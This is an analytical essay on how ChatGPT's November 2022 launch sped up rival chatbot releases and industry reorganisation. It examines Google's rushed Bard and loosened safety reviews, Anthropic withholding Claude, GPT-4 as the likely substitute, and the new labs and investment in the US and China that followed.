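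Many of the products had names, and some were scheduled for the company's May conference. They included a studio for making and editing images, a third version of AI Test Kitchen, and a tool that would write and correct code for Android apps. Google was also working on a wallpaper maker for its phones, a background feature for YouTube and an app for viewing shoes in 3D. A company is unlikely to think up so many products in under two weeks, so most were probably in development before ChatGPT launched. None of the products the *Times* listed was a stand-alone chatbot for the general public, though the new version of AI Test Kitchen came closest.

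Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had spent little time at the company since 2019. Pichai invited them back that December for several meetings, where they approved plans and suggested ways to put more chatbot features into search. Google also reassigned people in research and in Trust and Safety, the department that deals with harmful content, to help produce new AI products until the May conference. The *Times* reported this as a "code red" on 21 December. According to Bloomberg's sources, as relayed by The Decoder, the code red also required every Google service with more than a billion users to include some generative AI within months.

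Pichai later denied declaring a code red, according to the article *Google is now the best at AI*, but Grant and Metz had a memo and an audio recording to support their report that he had upended the work of numerous groups. Google's managers cited ChatGPT as the reason for the reshuffle, and no source describes a comparable one in the months before the chatbot's launch.

### A hundred days to Bard

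*WIRED* published the fullest account of what followed in March 2025, after interviewing more than 50 current and former Google employees. Google set a 100-day deadline to build a rival to ChatGPT. It moved about 100 people onto the project and diverted computing power to it from other work. About 80,000 employees then helped test the result.

A hundred people was a small team for Google, which announced about 12,000 job cuts that January. A team that size was enough because LaMDA already existed, and most of the remaining work was turning it into something the public could use. The launch therefore affected the last stage of a project that had been running for years.

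Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March 2023, 111 days after ChatGPT's launch. The date 100 days before Bard's opening was 11 December, in the same period as the executives' first review. If Google's 100-day deadline was set around then, the company met it almost to the day.

Hinton and others thought that Microsoft's new search engine, more than ChatGPT itself, had forced Google to act. The trade publication Search Engine Land reported on 4 January that Microsoft was going to add ChatGPT's technology to Bing. On 2 February, Microsoft invited journalists to an event on the 7th. Google announced Bard on the 6th, but only selected testers could use it at the time. In Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?*, editorial director Danny Goodwin called Bard at that stage "vaporware", meaning a product that a company advertises before it exists.

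Elizabeth Reid, a Google vice president in charge of search, denied at the antitrust trial that the company had rushed Bard out because of Bing, as a government lawyer suggested. She acknowledged that Bard had given a wrong answer when Google unveiled it, but said Google had been hesitant to put the technology forward because it was very new, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google VP Says Bard Chatbot Wasn’t Rushed Out to Beat Microsoft* (2023). That hesitation is hard to reconcile with Google's explanation to the *Journal* that it wanted Bard in testers' hands although it wasn't perfect. As a defence witness, Reid also had every reason to play down the effect of a competitor.

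The dates suggest that ChatGPT led Google to review its plans and begin moving staff, since both happened before the first reports about Bing in January. Microsoft very probably determined the day of Google's announcement, and its plans may have added to the pressure. According to MediaPost, the Justice Department argued that Google issued an internal mandate when the Bing deal became public. But a deadline set in December could explain the public opening in late March without Bing.

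Bard's wrong answer was about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value. Executives had given this kind of damage as their reason for keeping LaMDA private, and a year earlier it would probably have ended the project. Google still released Bard to the public six weeks later, which is good evidence that its attitude to risk had changed.

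### What happened to the safety reviews

Google appears to have both brought its product forward and checked it less. *WIRED* reported that the company cut short a safety review that used to take months, and former employees told the magazine that Google had overruled their objections. Google disputes their account.

Google's plans partly support what the former employees said. The presentation described in *Deccan Herald* listed getting facts right, ensuring safety and removing misinformation as the most important aims for the chatbot version of search. Google set a lower standard for other products, where it would try to curb hateful, dangerous and misleading output rather than prevent it, for example by blocking certain words. The *Times* also reported that Google would look for ways to let teams developing AI carry out their own reviews, and would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing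 to take.

Lowering the review standard goes further than the "green lane" for quicker approval, because it means accepting some products that would previously have failed. How much that matters depends on the product. Few people would object to a less demanding review for a wallpaper maker, and Google said it would be stricter with search, where mistakes could mislead far more people. The main risks it listed were copyright, privacy and antitrust, all of which could lead to lawsuits against the company.

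The transfer of Trust and Safety staff is harder to interpret. If these employees advised the teams building the products, they may have caught problems earlier than an outside reviewer would. If they spent the time getting products ready for May, fewer people were left to object to a release. Google also kept some precautions that OpenAI had skipped. It gave Bard to selected testers first and then opened it to the public in two countries through a waiting list, whereas anyone with an account could use ChatGPT from its first day.

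Google remained concerned about safety review after ChatGPT's launch. RTInsights' *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* reported that James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for technology and society, told a San Francisco conference shortly after the launch that such technologies brought "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges". Within weeks, the company was planning to accept more of those risks. Reviewers had kept Google's chatbot from wider release since 2020, and there is no sign that the company had intended to loosen the rules before November 2022. ChatGPT's launch appears to have caused the change, although another company's successful chatbot might have had the same effect a few months later.

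### Keeping research to itself

Google also became more secretive. After ChatGPT launched, its researchers needed additional approval before publishing relevant work on AI, according to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*. Some employees feared that competitors would publish the same discoveries first. Others worried that managers would use the rule to suppress embarrassing papers, like the one that had led to Gebru's departure. The company replied that responsible AI remained a top priority.

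Unlike nearly everything else Google did in those months, this change could have slowed other developers down. The best-known example of what rivals gained from Google's openness is the transformer. Google researchers described it in a public paper in 2017, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. If Google had kept the transformer to itself, somebody else might have come up with something similar, but OpenAI would have had a harder start.

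Competitors could already use the transformer and everything else Google had published before the restriction began in 2023. The restriction could only keep later ideas from them, and only imperfectly, because researchers change jobs and take what they know with them. Shazeer had already left to found his own company. The rule could also have hurt Google, because scientists who want credit for their discoveries may prefer an employer that lets them publish.

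Holding back research therefore probably slowed rivals only modestly at first, and more as unpublished results accumulated. ChatGPT launched five years after the transformer paper was published. With a similar delay, an idea held back in 2023 might not have mattered to the public until 2028. This slowdown should be weighed against any acceleration that ChatGPT caused through Bard.

### "A few months down the line"

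In October 2025 Pichai told a business conference that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, Google would "probably" have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". In the same answer, reported in NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*, he said that the product had still had many problems and that releasing it then would have been very risky.

If "a few months" means three to six months after ChatGPT's launch, Google would otherwise have released its chatbot between the end of February and the end of May 2023. It released Bard on 21 March, which is at most ten weeks earlier than it otherwise would have, and could even be three weeks later. Taken literally, then, Pichai's estimate implies that an emergency project with a 100-day deadline would have achieved almost nothing.

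The rest of his answer makes that hard to believe. Pichai said that Google had not got its chatbot to a level where "people would have been okay with Google putting out that product". He added that he was excited when ChatGPT appeared, because he knew "the window had shifted". He seems to have meant that the public would now accept a chatbot with faults. But he had been asked to imagine that OpenAI had not caused this shift. Google would then have had to wait for a better chatbot or for another company to change people's expectations.

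Pichai was also speaking nearly three years later, as chief executive of a company long teased for coming second. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* quotes him as saying "We knew" before the phrase about a different world. Those words make his remark a claim about what Google's managers believed in 2022, rather than a guess. If they did know it, some plan or memo should show a date.

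The surviving evidence gives no date that Google had set, before ChatGPT's launch, for releasing a public chatbot. According to Reid, Google had been giving internal demonstrations of search products that used tools like LaMDA since early 2022. Lemoine described a possible release in May 2022, which did not happen. In December 2022, executives reviewed plans that included another version of the test app, due in May 2023. In its ruling on remedies in the search case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) mentioned Project Magi, an effort to bring generative AI into search, which became the summaries that Google introduced above its search results in 2024. The court's account gives no start date for Magi and mentions no plan for a public chatbot before ChatGPT.

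Without a dated plan, we can only estimate from Google's past behavior when it would have released Bard if ChatGPT had not launched. Google had refused to release its chatbot for more than two years, which suggests it would not have changed its mind by spring 2023. But it had brought the public slightly closer to the chatbot each year, with a paper in 2020, a stage demonstration in 2021 and a test app in 2022. A broader release in 2023 would have continued the trend, and the May conference was the natural occasion. If Google would have released Bard then, ChatGPT brought the release forward by about seven weeks.

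Alternatively, Google might have waited until a competitor alarmed it. OpenAI planned to release GPT-4 with some sort of chatbot in early 2023, and released the model on 14 March. If Google had then taken the same 111 days to respond, Bard would have opened to the public on about 3 July, fifteen weeks later than it did. The delay would have been longer if GPT-4 had caused less alarm than ChatGPT did, and shorter if Google had made progress on a product in the meantime.

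A reasonable estimate, therefore, is that ChatGPT's launch led Google to release a public chatbot two to four months sooner than it otherwise would have, though the delay could have been much longer if no other company had pressured Google to release one. Pichai's "few months" is close to this estimate if counted from Bard's release rather than ChatGPT's.

### What the launch caused and what it hastened

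Some of Google's steps besides Bard had begun long before ChatGPT's launch, and others seem to have started only after ChatGPT made them urgent.

| Step | Evidence from before ChatGPT | Likely effect of the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Building the LaMDA model | Google announced it in May 2021 | None; already under way |
| Image and coding tools for 2023 | A long list was ready for review within two weeks | Mostly under way; some perhaps hastened |
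| Generative AI in search | Internal demonstrations from early 2022 | Hastened, by an unknown amount |
| Emergency reassignment of staff | No comparable move reported | Caused |
| Public release of Bard | Repeated refusals and a limited test app | Hastened, probably by two to four months |
| Announcing Bard on 6 February | None | Caused only indirectly, through Microsoft's event |
| Shorter reviews and a lower bar | Reviewers had blocked wider release since 2020 | Caused |
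| Extra approval before publishing research | A tradition of open publication | Probably caused |
| Merging Google Brain and DeepMind | Manyika had urged the two to work together | Hastened, perhaps by years |
| Gemini | Google was already training large models | Changed in form; effect on timing unclear |

The merger is the most important of these for later AI development. Google had owned DeepMind, a London laboratory, since 2014, and it also had a separate research unit, Google Brain, that worked on many of the same problems. In April 2023 the company combined them as Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge. Manyika told *WIRED* that, months before ChatGPT came out, he had urged Pichai to get the two groups working together.

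His account shows that the idea existed, but not that Google had decided to act on it. Executives recommend many things that never happen, and people tend to remember the recommendations that turned out well. The laboratories could also have worked together without merging. Google had kept them apart for nine years and merged them within five months of ChatGPT's launch, so the launch surely contributed to the decision. Without that pressure, Pichai might have settled for a few joint projects.

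The decision to merge Brain and DeepMind also led to Gemini, a family of AI models that the merged laboratory released in December 2023. Pichai mentioned both the merger and Gemini when he described how Google had accelerated its plans after ChatGPT. Google would have trained a new large model in 2023 anyway, since it already had the researchers and made its own chips. But Brain and DeepMind might have trained separate models, each with less computing power. Combining their people and chips may have produced a stronger model sooner, despite the time lost to the reorganisation.

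The results took far longer to appear than Bard had. Gemini arrived more than a year after ChatGPT, and according to *Google is now the best at AI*, Google needed just under three years to catch up with its rivals and overtake them. By December 2025, Altman was declaring a code red of his own because Gemini was gaining ground, Fortune (2025) reported. Google said in May 2026 that 900 million people regularly used its Gemini chatbot, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026).

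If merging Brain and DeepMind is what made Google a much stronger competitor to OpenAI some years later, that was ChatGPT's largest effect on Google. But Google's money, chips and researchers might have made it as strong with two separate laboratories. Bard's release can be compared with a conference date or with GPT-4's release, but there is no similar date for judging how long Brain and DeepMind would have stayed separate without ChatGPT.

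## Whether another chatbot would have arrived within months

Without ChatGPT, how long Google kept its chatbot back would have depended largely on whether and when another company alarmed it. ChatGPT may have started the rush a year or more early if nobody else was close, but its launch mattered much less if a similar product was only weeks behind. To have the same effect, another chatbot had to come out soon and become popular with the public. Becoming popular was harder, since the chatbots that companies had already released in 2022 had not caught on.

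### OpenAI's next model

The most likely substitute for ChatGPT was OpenAI's own next product. The company finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and Altman recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that the original plan was to launch a chatbot with it. He said that in November OpenAI still expected to release GPT-4 in January 2023.

OpenAI discussed building a chatbot before it began selling access to GPT-3, but thought its models were too weak. Later it noticed that developers were chatting with the models in the Playground, a web page meant for testing them. Schulman, who led the work on ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his team spent most of 2022 on a conversational assistant built on GPT-3.5. He said that when GPT-4 was ready for tuning, everyone got excited about it and "forgot about chat for a little while".

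The order to release the weaker chatbot came about 17 November, thirteen days before the launch, and confused some of the employees who had been preparing GPT-4 all year. According to the *New York Times* article reprinted by the Khaleej Times, executives changed the plan because they feared that a rival would launch first and thought that feedback on an old model would help them improve the new one. Altman told Stratechery that he wanted to release the chat format first, with a weaker model. He worried that if the format and GPT-4 came out together, people who had seen neither would feel as if a machine had passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer's conversation from a person's.

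Brockman gave Kahn a less flattering account. He said that after test users responded lukewarmly, OpenAI tried to build specialist chatbots for professionals but struggled, partly because it lacked the right data. It then released ChatGPT almost as a "Hail Mary". Kahn also pointed out that OpenAI was raising money at the time, though the company called the timing a coincidence.

All of these motives could have played a part, but none of them made the launch inevitable. Altman recalled that most of the staff expected little from a GPT-3.5 chatbot because they had grown used to GPT-4, and that he finally just told them to do it. He was speaking more than two years later, when having believed in ChatGPT reflected well on him. Still, Brockman admitted he had had doubts, and the accounts agree that the decision was late and unpopular. If Altman had sided with the majority, OpenAI would have gone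 back to preparing GPT-4.

It is hard to say when GPT-4 would have come out if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT. OpenAI missed its January target and released the model on 14 March, and ChatGPT may have caused some of the delay. Altman described the months after the launch as a scramble to turn a research laboratory into a large company while keeping the servers running. Some of the people who would have been preparing GPT-4 presumably spent that winter working on ChatGPT.

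The launch could also have helped OpenAI finish GPT-4. Schulman remembered the first tuned versions as occasionally amazing but prone to making things up and producing "pretty unhinged outputs". The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that the prompts OpenAI used to teach the model what to refuse came mainly from its own users. Without ChatGPT, OpenAI would have had fewer conversations to learn from, and might have needed longer or released a rougher model.

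OpenAI had considered waiting longer to release GPT-4. In the same report, it described "acceleration risk", the danger that a release sets off a race between developers, lowers safety standards and brings advanced AI sooner. It gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety work before the release. It also asked forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions how different ways of releasing the model would affect the risk. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce it, as would publicizing the model less than GPT-3.

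The best estimate is still that, without ChatGPT, GPT-4 would have appeared between January and March 2023. A further six-month wait would have moved the release to between July and September, but that seems unlikely because OpenAI's executives were already so worried about rivals in November 2022 that they rushed out an older model.

GPT-4 would probably have found a large audience. Altman thought that launching ChatGPT with it would have produced a "mega, mega viral moment", and that the lower demand for GPT-3.5 had been important in helping OpenAI cope. He is not a neutral judge of his own product, but GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5. OpenAI's analysis also concluded that GPT-4 would affect other countries mainly by increasing demand there for competing products.

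Quieter publicity would not have helped much, because OpenAI had already launched ChatGPT quietly. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice the launch, according to an *Atlantic* report quoted by Willison. Staff joked about the phrase "low-key research preview" and printed it on stickers. When Brockman tweeted in December that ChatGPT had two million users, Altman asked him to delete the tweet. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* acknowledges that quiet publicity has a limited effect when a product offers new abilities that are easy to use.

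Price is a better reason for doubt. ChatGPT cost OpenAI "single-digit cents" a conversation, according to Altman. Five million visits a day, with one conversation each, would cost between $50,000 and $450,000 a day. GPT-4 was more expensive to run, and in March 2023 OpenAI offered it only to ChatGPT's paying subscribers. The original plan included chatbots that would let people try GPT-4, but OpenAI might have charged for them or made people wait, and many people who tried ChatGPT out of curiosity would not have bothered.

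Microsoft had less to lose by giving GPT-4 away, even if a chatbot disrupted search, because Bing had only about 3% of the search market, by Kahn's figures. Altman confirmed to Stratechery that the model first reached the public through Bing's chatbot in February. But Microsoft may have chosen that date because of ChatGPT's success.

If people had first encountered chatbots through Bing, they might also have reacted differently. Most would have had no better chatbot to compare with Bing's, which insulted users, and they might have dismissed it as another version of Microsoft's Tay. Google would still have had reason to worry about its search business.

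### The chatbot Anthropic held back

Anthropic had a similar chatbot before ChatGPT came out. In *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile of the company, Perrigo reported that its team of roughly 50 people finished training Claude in the summer of 2022 and were in awe of it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, decided to keep testing it internally instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later.

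Amodei gave his reasons again in a February 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). He had worried that releasing Claude would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He called the situation a "one-time overhang", in which a few companies could see how powerful the models were but the public could not. Once another company had released a chatbot, Anthropic felt free to release its own. Amodei thought that "the world probably gained a few months" and that Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI as a result. He called this "very commercially expensive", and Perrigo put the likely cost in the billions of dollars.

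Holding Claude back could have gained the world about three months at most. Perrigo's dates put the end of Claude's training only three months before ChatGPT's launch, and Anthropic would have needed some of that time to prepare a public release. The gain also depends on whether Claude would have caught on. Few people had heard of Anthropic, and it wasn't ready for millions of users. According to Summify's summary of an interview with Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, he said the company held Claude back partly because its infrastructure for serving users was underdeveloped. A release in September 2022 might have reached only people who already followed AI.

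Roose (2023) described the decision differently in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, writing after several weeks at the company that employees had feared people would misuse the chatbot. Anthropic may well have had more than one reason, but these reasons would have stopped applying at different times. It could have built better infrastructure within months. Fear of misuse might have delayed a release for longer. Testers kept finding new dangers in Claude 2 and delayed that model by months, though Anthropic still released it in July 2023. If Anthropic was afraid of starting a race, it would have had to wait until another company started one.

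If Amodei's explanation is right, Anthropic would presumably have waited for GPT-4 or Bing to launch before releasing Claude, much as it did in March 2023. It could have launched sooner to raise money by selling access to Claude. Roose reported that the company needed hundreds of millions of dollars for processors, and one of its largest investors, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed in November 2022. But there is no evidence that Anthropic had planned a public launch before ChatGPT's.

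In the 2026 interview, Amodei was trying to show that Anthropic's caution was sincere, so he had reason to make the sacrifice sound large. But the basic facts were already public. Roose reported in July 2023 that Anthropic had withheld an early Claude, and the CSET paper praised the company for it a few months later. Amodei sounded less certain when he spoke to Perrigo in 2024. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he said, "but it's not totally clear-cut."

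The answer is even less clear if OpenAI knew about Claude. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that rumours circulated inside OpenAI that Anthropic would soon release a chatbot. This fits the *Times* report that executives feared being upstaged. The rumours were evidently wrong, but OpenAI could not be sure of that.

One participant in an online discussion about Anthropic suspected that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT in substantial part because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude and been impressed. He gave this only about a 30% chance, though he considered it the most likely of many possible explanations. OpenAI's team had started building the assistant in early 2022, months before Anthropic finished training Claude. News of Claude therefore can't have started the project, but it may well have determined when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

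Suppose OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT before Claude, and would otherwise have waited for GPT-4. Then Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back delayed the first popular chatbot by up to three months compared with releasing Claude in September 2022. But the first popular chatbot still arrived between one and three and a half months earlier than it would have if Anthropic had never built Claude.

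Another participant in the discussion ranked a developer's options in the same order, from the one that speeds up AI least to the one that speeds it up most: building nothing, building a system in complete secrecy, building one that competitors hear about, demonstrating it, and releasing it. He added that the launch was still OpenAI's decision, and that the excitement would not have come when it did if OpenAI had kept ChatGPT to itself, as Anthropic had kept Claude.

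Amodei, like Hassabis, spoke of a prisoner's dilemma. If OpenAI acted on the rumour, it was reacting to a betrayal that had not happened. A company that wants to avoid a race would therefore have to convince its rivals that it isn't about to release anything, or keep them from finding out what it has. Both are difficult in an industry where people change employers often and have friends at competing companies.

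### Chatbots that started no race

The public already had other chatbots to try in 2022. In August, Meta released BlenderBot 3 in the United States. In September, De Freitas and Shazeer's new company opened Character.AI, a website where people can talk to invented characters and imitations of famous people. DeepMind described its chatbot Sparrow that month but did not let the public use it. On 15 November, Meta put up a demo of Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, and took it down within three days after scientists complained that it produced convincing nonsense.

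BlenderBot, Character.AI and Galactica are not known to have caused an emergency at Google or anywhere else. All three were free, so free access can't have been enough to make a chatbot popular. Some OpenAI employees took Meta's failures as a sign that ChatGPT would do badly too, according to the Khaleej Times article. That was a sensible inference from the available examples.

Quality explains part of the difference. Galactica made things up, which was especially damaging in a tool for scientists. BlenderBot embarrassed Meta by repeating conspiracy theories, yet Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, later called it boring and blamed Meta's safety precautions.

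Usefulness also mattered. Schulman told Patel that, judging by the published examples, Google's Meena and LaMDA were very good at conversation but couldn't help him rewrite his code. He thought they were suited mainly to "fun applications", such as pretending to be somebody. Character.AI turned this kind of entertainment into a product. Such a site could attract a large audience without worrying a search company much. ChatGPT worried Google because people asked it questions they might otherwise have typed into a search box.

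In a 2023 interview with Kara Manke for the University of California, Berkeley, Schulman said ChatGPT succeeded because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality and "maybe slightly above threshold" in how rarely it made things up. He also credited its users, who showed one another what it could do.

This last reason helps explain why testing had given so little sign of how popular the chatbot would be. Schulman remembered 30 or 40 friends and relatives who liked it, though "no one really raved about it". Even by his colleague Fedus's count, only about five testers in 50 used it every day. In early 2023, ChatGPT had about 30 million users and was getting roughly five million visits a day. If those users had come back daily at the same rate as the testers, there would have been three million of them a day. The public may not have liked ChatGPT much better than the testers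 did, but there were far more people to pass on ideas for using it.

Luck must have played some part too. When people adopt a product because others are using it, a small early advantage can grow very large, so another chatbot of the same quality could have caught on more slowly. Luck would have mattered most for substitutes only about as good as ChatGPT, such as the early Claude. GPT-4 was far enough above Schulman's threshold that it would have needed less luck.

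Small companies might also have built a substitute from OpenAI's models. When Patel asked whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with the tools that OpenAI sold for adapting its models, Schulman thought a developer could have come "decently close" if the tools had worked with GPT-3.5, but he couldn't remember whether they did. The developer would have needed several rounds of having people correct the model's answers and then training it on the corrections. It would have been easier to put a chat page on top of the instruction-following model that OpenAI released shortly before ChatGPT, though that model was worse at recognising what it didn't know.

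In another interview, excerpted in TeamDay's *John Schulman*, Schulman said that "with full hindsight" a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 as early as 2018 or 2019. If he is right, the main obstacle for several years was that nobody knew exactly what to build, so it is risky to assume that somebody would soon have built a popular chatbot just because it had become possible. Altman told Stratechery that copywriting was the only field where customers had managed to build a real business on GPT-3. Outside developers were apparently no quicker than OpenAI to see how many people wanted a general assistant. A small company that saw this demand would have struggled to pay for millions of free conversations.

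### The likely delay

| Candidate | Likely date without ChatGPT | Confidence in the date | Chance of a comparable public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 with a chatbot | January to March 2023 | High | High if free, moderate if not |
| Microsoft's Bing with GPT-4 | February 2023 or some months later | Moderate | Moderate |
| Anthropic's Claude | Soon after another company's launch | Moderate | Low |
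| Google's chatbot | May to July 2023, or much later if no rival appeared | Low | Moderate |
| Character.AI | Already public in September 2022 | Certain | Low as a rival to search |
| Another chatbot from Meta | Sometime in 2023 | Low | Low |
| DeepMind's Sparrow | 2023 at the earliest | Low | Low |
| A small company using OpenAI's models | No particular date | Low | Low |

The ratings are rough judgements, and they make the number of independent backups look larger than it was, because most of the candidates depended on one another. Bing needed GPT-4, and Anthropic and perhaps Google were waiting for somebody else to go first. If GPT-4 and Bing each had a 70% chance of appearing by the end of March, the chance that neither appeared could be close to 30%, rather than the 9% it would be if they were independent, because a serious fault in GPT-4 would have delayed both. If neither had appeared,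 Claude and Google's chatbot might have stayed unreleased as well.

GPT-4 would nevertheless have been a good substitute for ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had not launched and GPT-4 had still come out on 14 March, the public would have discovered capable chatbots 104 days later than it did. If OpenAI had kept to its January target for GPT-4, the delay would have been only one or two months. Christiano's guess that GPT-4 would have had much the same effect as ChatGPT therefore looks sound. Habryka was right that nobody outside OpenAI was about to release a substitute, but OpenAI itself was.

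A later start to the competition might also have been more sudden. When GPT-4 came out, Google had already been working on its response to ChatGPT for three months. Without ChatGPT, Google would have had to start then, against a much stronger product, and its managers might have reassigned even more people and taken even more shortcuts. By the end of 2023, the competition could have looked much as it actually did. The shock of GPT-4's release might, however, have increased public support for regulation.

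The estimate of three and a half months also assumes that ordinary people could have used GPT-4 easily. If OpenAI had charged for it from the start and Bing had put people off, most of the public might not have used a good chatbot until someone offered one free. That could have taken until summer 2023, when Google might have been ready, or longer if Google had seen no reason to hurry.

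## Whether the launch brought in new developers and new money

GPT-4 would probably have alarmed Google by the spring of 2023 even without ChatGPT. Companies founded after the launch could be a more lasting effect of ChatGPT, unless they would have appeared anyway.

Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* (2025) gave the popular account, in which OpenAI "accidentally started an arms race", Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, and Chinese technology companies rushed to build chatbots. Some of this had begun before the public had heard of ChatGPT.

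### Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Apple

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and more in 2021. On 23 January 2023 it announced a much larger investment, which The Economist's *The race of the AI labs heats up* put at $10 billion. ChatGPT can't have started the negotiations, because *The Wall Street Journal* had reported in October 2022, about six weeks before the launch, that the two companies were in advanced talks about new funding. The launch may have improved OpenAI's terms or sped up the deal.

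Microsoft's plans for Bing also predated ChatGPT's launch. Jordi Ribas, who led Bing's engineers, wrote in February 2023 that OpenAI had shown Microsoft its next model in the summer of 2022, and that his team had then begun exploring how to build it into the search engine. This makes it more likely that Bing would have gained a chatbot without ChatGPT's launch, though not necessarily by February 2023.

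Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers on 24 February 2023, twelve weeks after ChatGPT. Meta's researchers estimated that developing the models took about five months on 2,048 chips, so the project must have been running by about late September 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Three days after the release, Mark Zuckerberg announced a new product group for generative AI, combining teams from across the company. That reorganisation has no known precursor and resembles Google's reassignment of staff in December.

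In October 2022, before the launch, Meta also told investors to expect capital spending of $34 billion to $39 billion in 2023, with AI capacity accounting for nearly all of the growth. It spent about $28 billion because it cut costs that winter, though ChatGPT may have changed what it bought.

Amazon had described a large language model for Alexa in August 2022 and was already testing a coding assistant. In April 2023 it announced Bedrock, a service that lets customers use language models from Amazon and other developers. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders that month that Amazon had been working on its own models for a while. In September Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. The investment probably mattered more for the competition than Bedrock did, because Anthropic badly needed money for chips. Amazon made the deal ten months after ChatGPT's launch and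 six months after GPT-4's, so it is hard to attribute to either.

Apple was slower, and didn't announce its own set of generative features until June 2024. Bloomberg reported in July 2023 that the company had created Ajax, its internal framework for building language models, in 2022. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, was won over to generative AI after spending the 2022 winter holidays trying GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from Microsoft that used OpenAI's technology. Copilot had been on general sale since June 2022, so a product older than ChatGPT may have persuaded him, although ChatGPT's fame could be the reason he was trying such tools that December.

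None of these four companies started working on language models because of ChatGPT. The launch probably made the work a higher priority at Meta and Apple, and perhaps at Amazon, but Microsoft had already committed to it.

### Companies founded in 2023

Researchers were leaving the large AI laboratories to start companies well before ChatGPT. Anthropic and the company behind Character.AI were founded in 2021. Adept and Inflection, whose founders included people from Google, OpenAI and DeepMind, followed in early 2022. Any estimate of how many new developers the launch brought in during 2023 must therefore exclude the companies that would have been founded that year at the earlier rate.

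Elon Musk's xAI is the best candidate for a developer that exists because of ChatGPT. Musk helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018. By late February 2023 he was reportedly recruiting researchers for a rival laboratory, and he registered xAI on 9 March, five days before OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4's release can't have prompted him, though Bing's chatbot might have. But Musk had been at odds with OpenAI for years and could pay for a laboratory himself. Without ChatGPT, GPT-4 would probably have provoked him in much the same way, and xAI would have started a few months later.

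Mistral, a French developer, has a weaker link to the launch. Arthur Mensch left DeepMind to found it in the spring of 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had worked on LLaMA at Meta. All three had the necessary skills before ChatGPT, but investors had since become more willing to fund a company like theirs. They gave Mistral €105 million in June, when it was weeks old and had no product. By then those investors had also seen GPT-4, so ChatGPT may not have been the only reason for their interest.

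Newcomers could catch up because knowledge spread quickly between labs. Many researchers had taken company jobs on condition that they could keep publishing. Yann LeCun of Meta told The Economist in early 2023 that nobody was ahead "by more than two to six months". The magazine tested ChatGPT against Google's chatbot, which was not yet public. Google's chatbot answered five of ten competition maths problems correctly, and ChatGPT answered three. On ten reading questions, ChatGPT got nine right and Google's chatbot got seven.

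The number of models then grew fast. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) cites a count by Britain's competition regulator of more than 120 new foundation models, the large models on which other products run, between September 2023 and April 2024. The count covers models rather than developers, and one company can release a dozen. By the autumn of 2024, many models had matched or passed GPT-4 on a widely used test of general knowledge. Three of the four economists who wrote the paper have advised technology companies, including Microsoft, on competition cases, and Microsoft benefits if regulators think the market is open. Still, OpenAI's lead clearly didn't keep others out.

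Former OpenAI executives founded some of the later entrants. Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever each started a company that investors valued in the billions before it had much to sell. Murati's company raised $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). ChatGPT's success surely made such founders more attractive to investors, but so did GPT-4 and OpenAI's later releases.

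### China

Chinese organisations had built very large language models by 2021. In June of that year the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. This comparison overstates Wu Dao's advantage, because it used only a fraction of its parameters for any given word, but it shows how much computing power the academy was willing to use. *ChatGPT's Meteoric Rise Sparks a U.S.-China AI Arms Race* (Sun, 2024) describes Wu Dao 2.0 as a response to GPT-3. If so, an OpenAI model had prompted a Chinese effort more than a year before ChatGPT's launch.

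Huawei also announced a large Chinese-language model in 2021, and Baidu, China's main search company, finished one with 260 billion parameters that December. According to a count by Chinese state research institutes that Reuters reported in May 2023, Chinese organisations had released 2 models with more than a billion parameters in 2020, 30 in 2021, 28 in 2022 and 19 so far in 2023. Nineteen in about five months is equivalent to about 46 a year, roughly 60% more than in 2022. By this measure, ChatGPT launched in the middle of a wave of releases that had begun in 2021 and levelled off.

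The count rose much faster later in the year. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said that China had 238 large models by October 2023, and complained that building so many wasted resources. Many used methods or models that other developers, including Meta, had published, so the number of organisations able to train a leading model from scratch was far smaller.

Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, followed much the same pattern as Google's Bard. Baidu had been developing its Ernie models since 2019 and had described a conversational model in 2021. After ChatGPT became popular, Baidu announced that it would finish testing a chatbot in March 2023, and it presented Ernie Bot on the 16th of that month. ChatGPT's launch probably brought that presentation forward. It had less influence over when the public could use Ernie Bot, because new Chinese rules took effect in August, and Baidu opened the chatbot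 to everyone at the end of that month after the government approved it.

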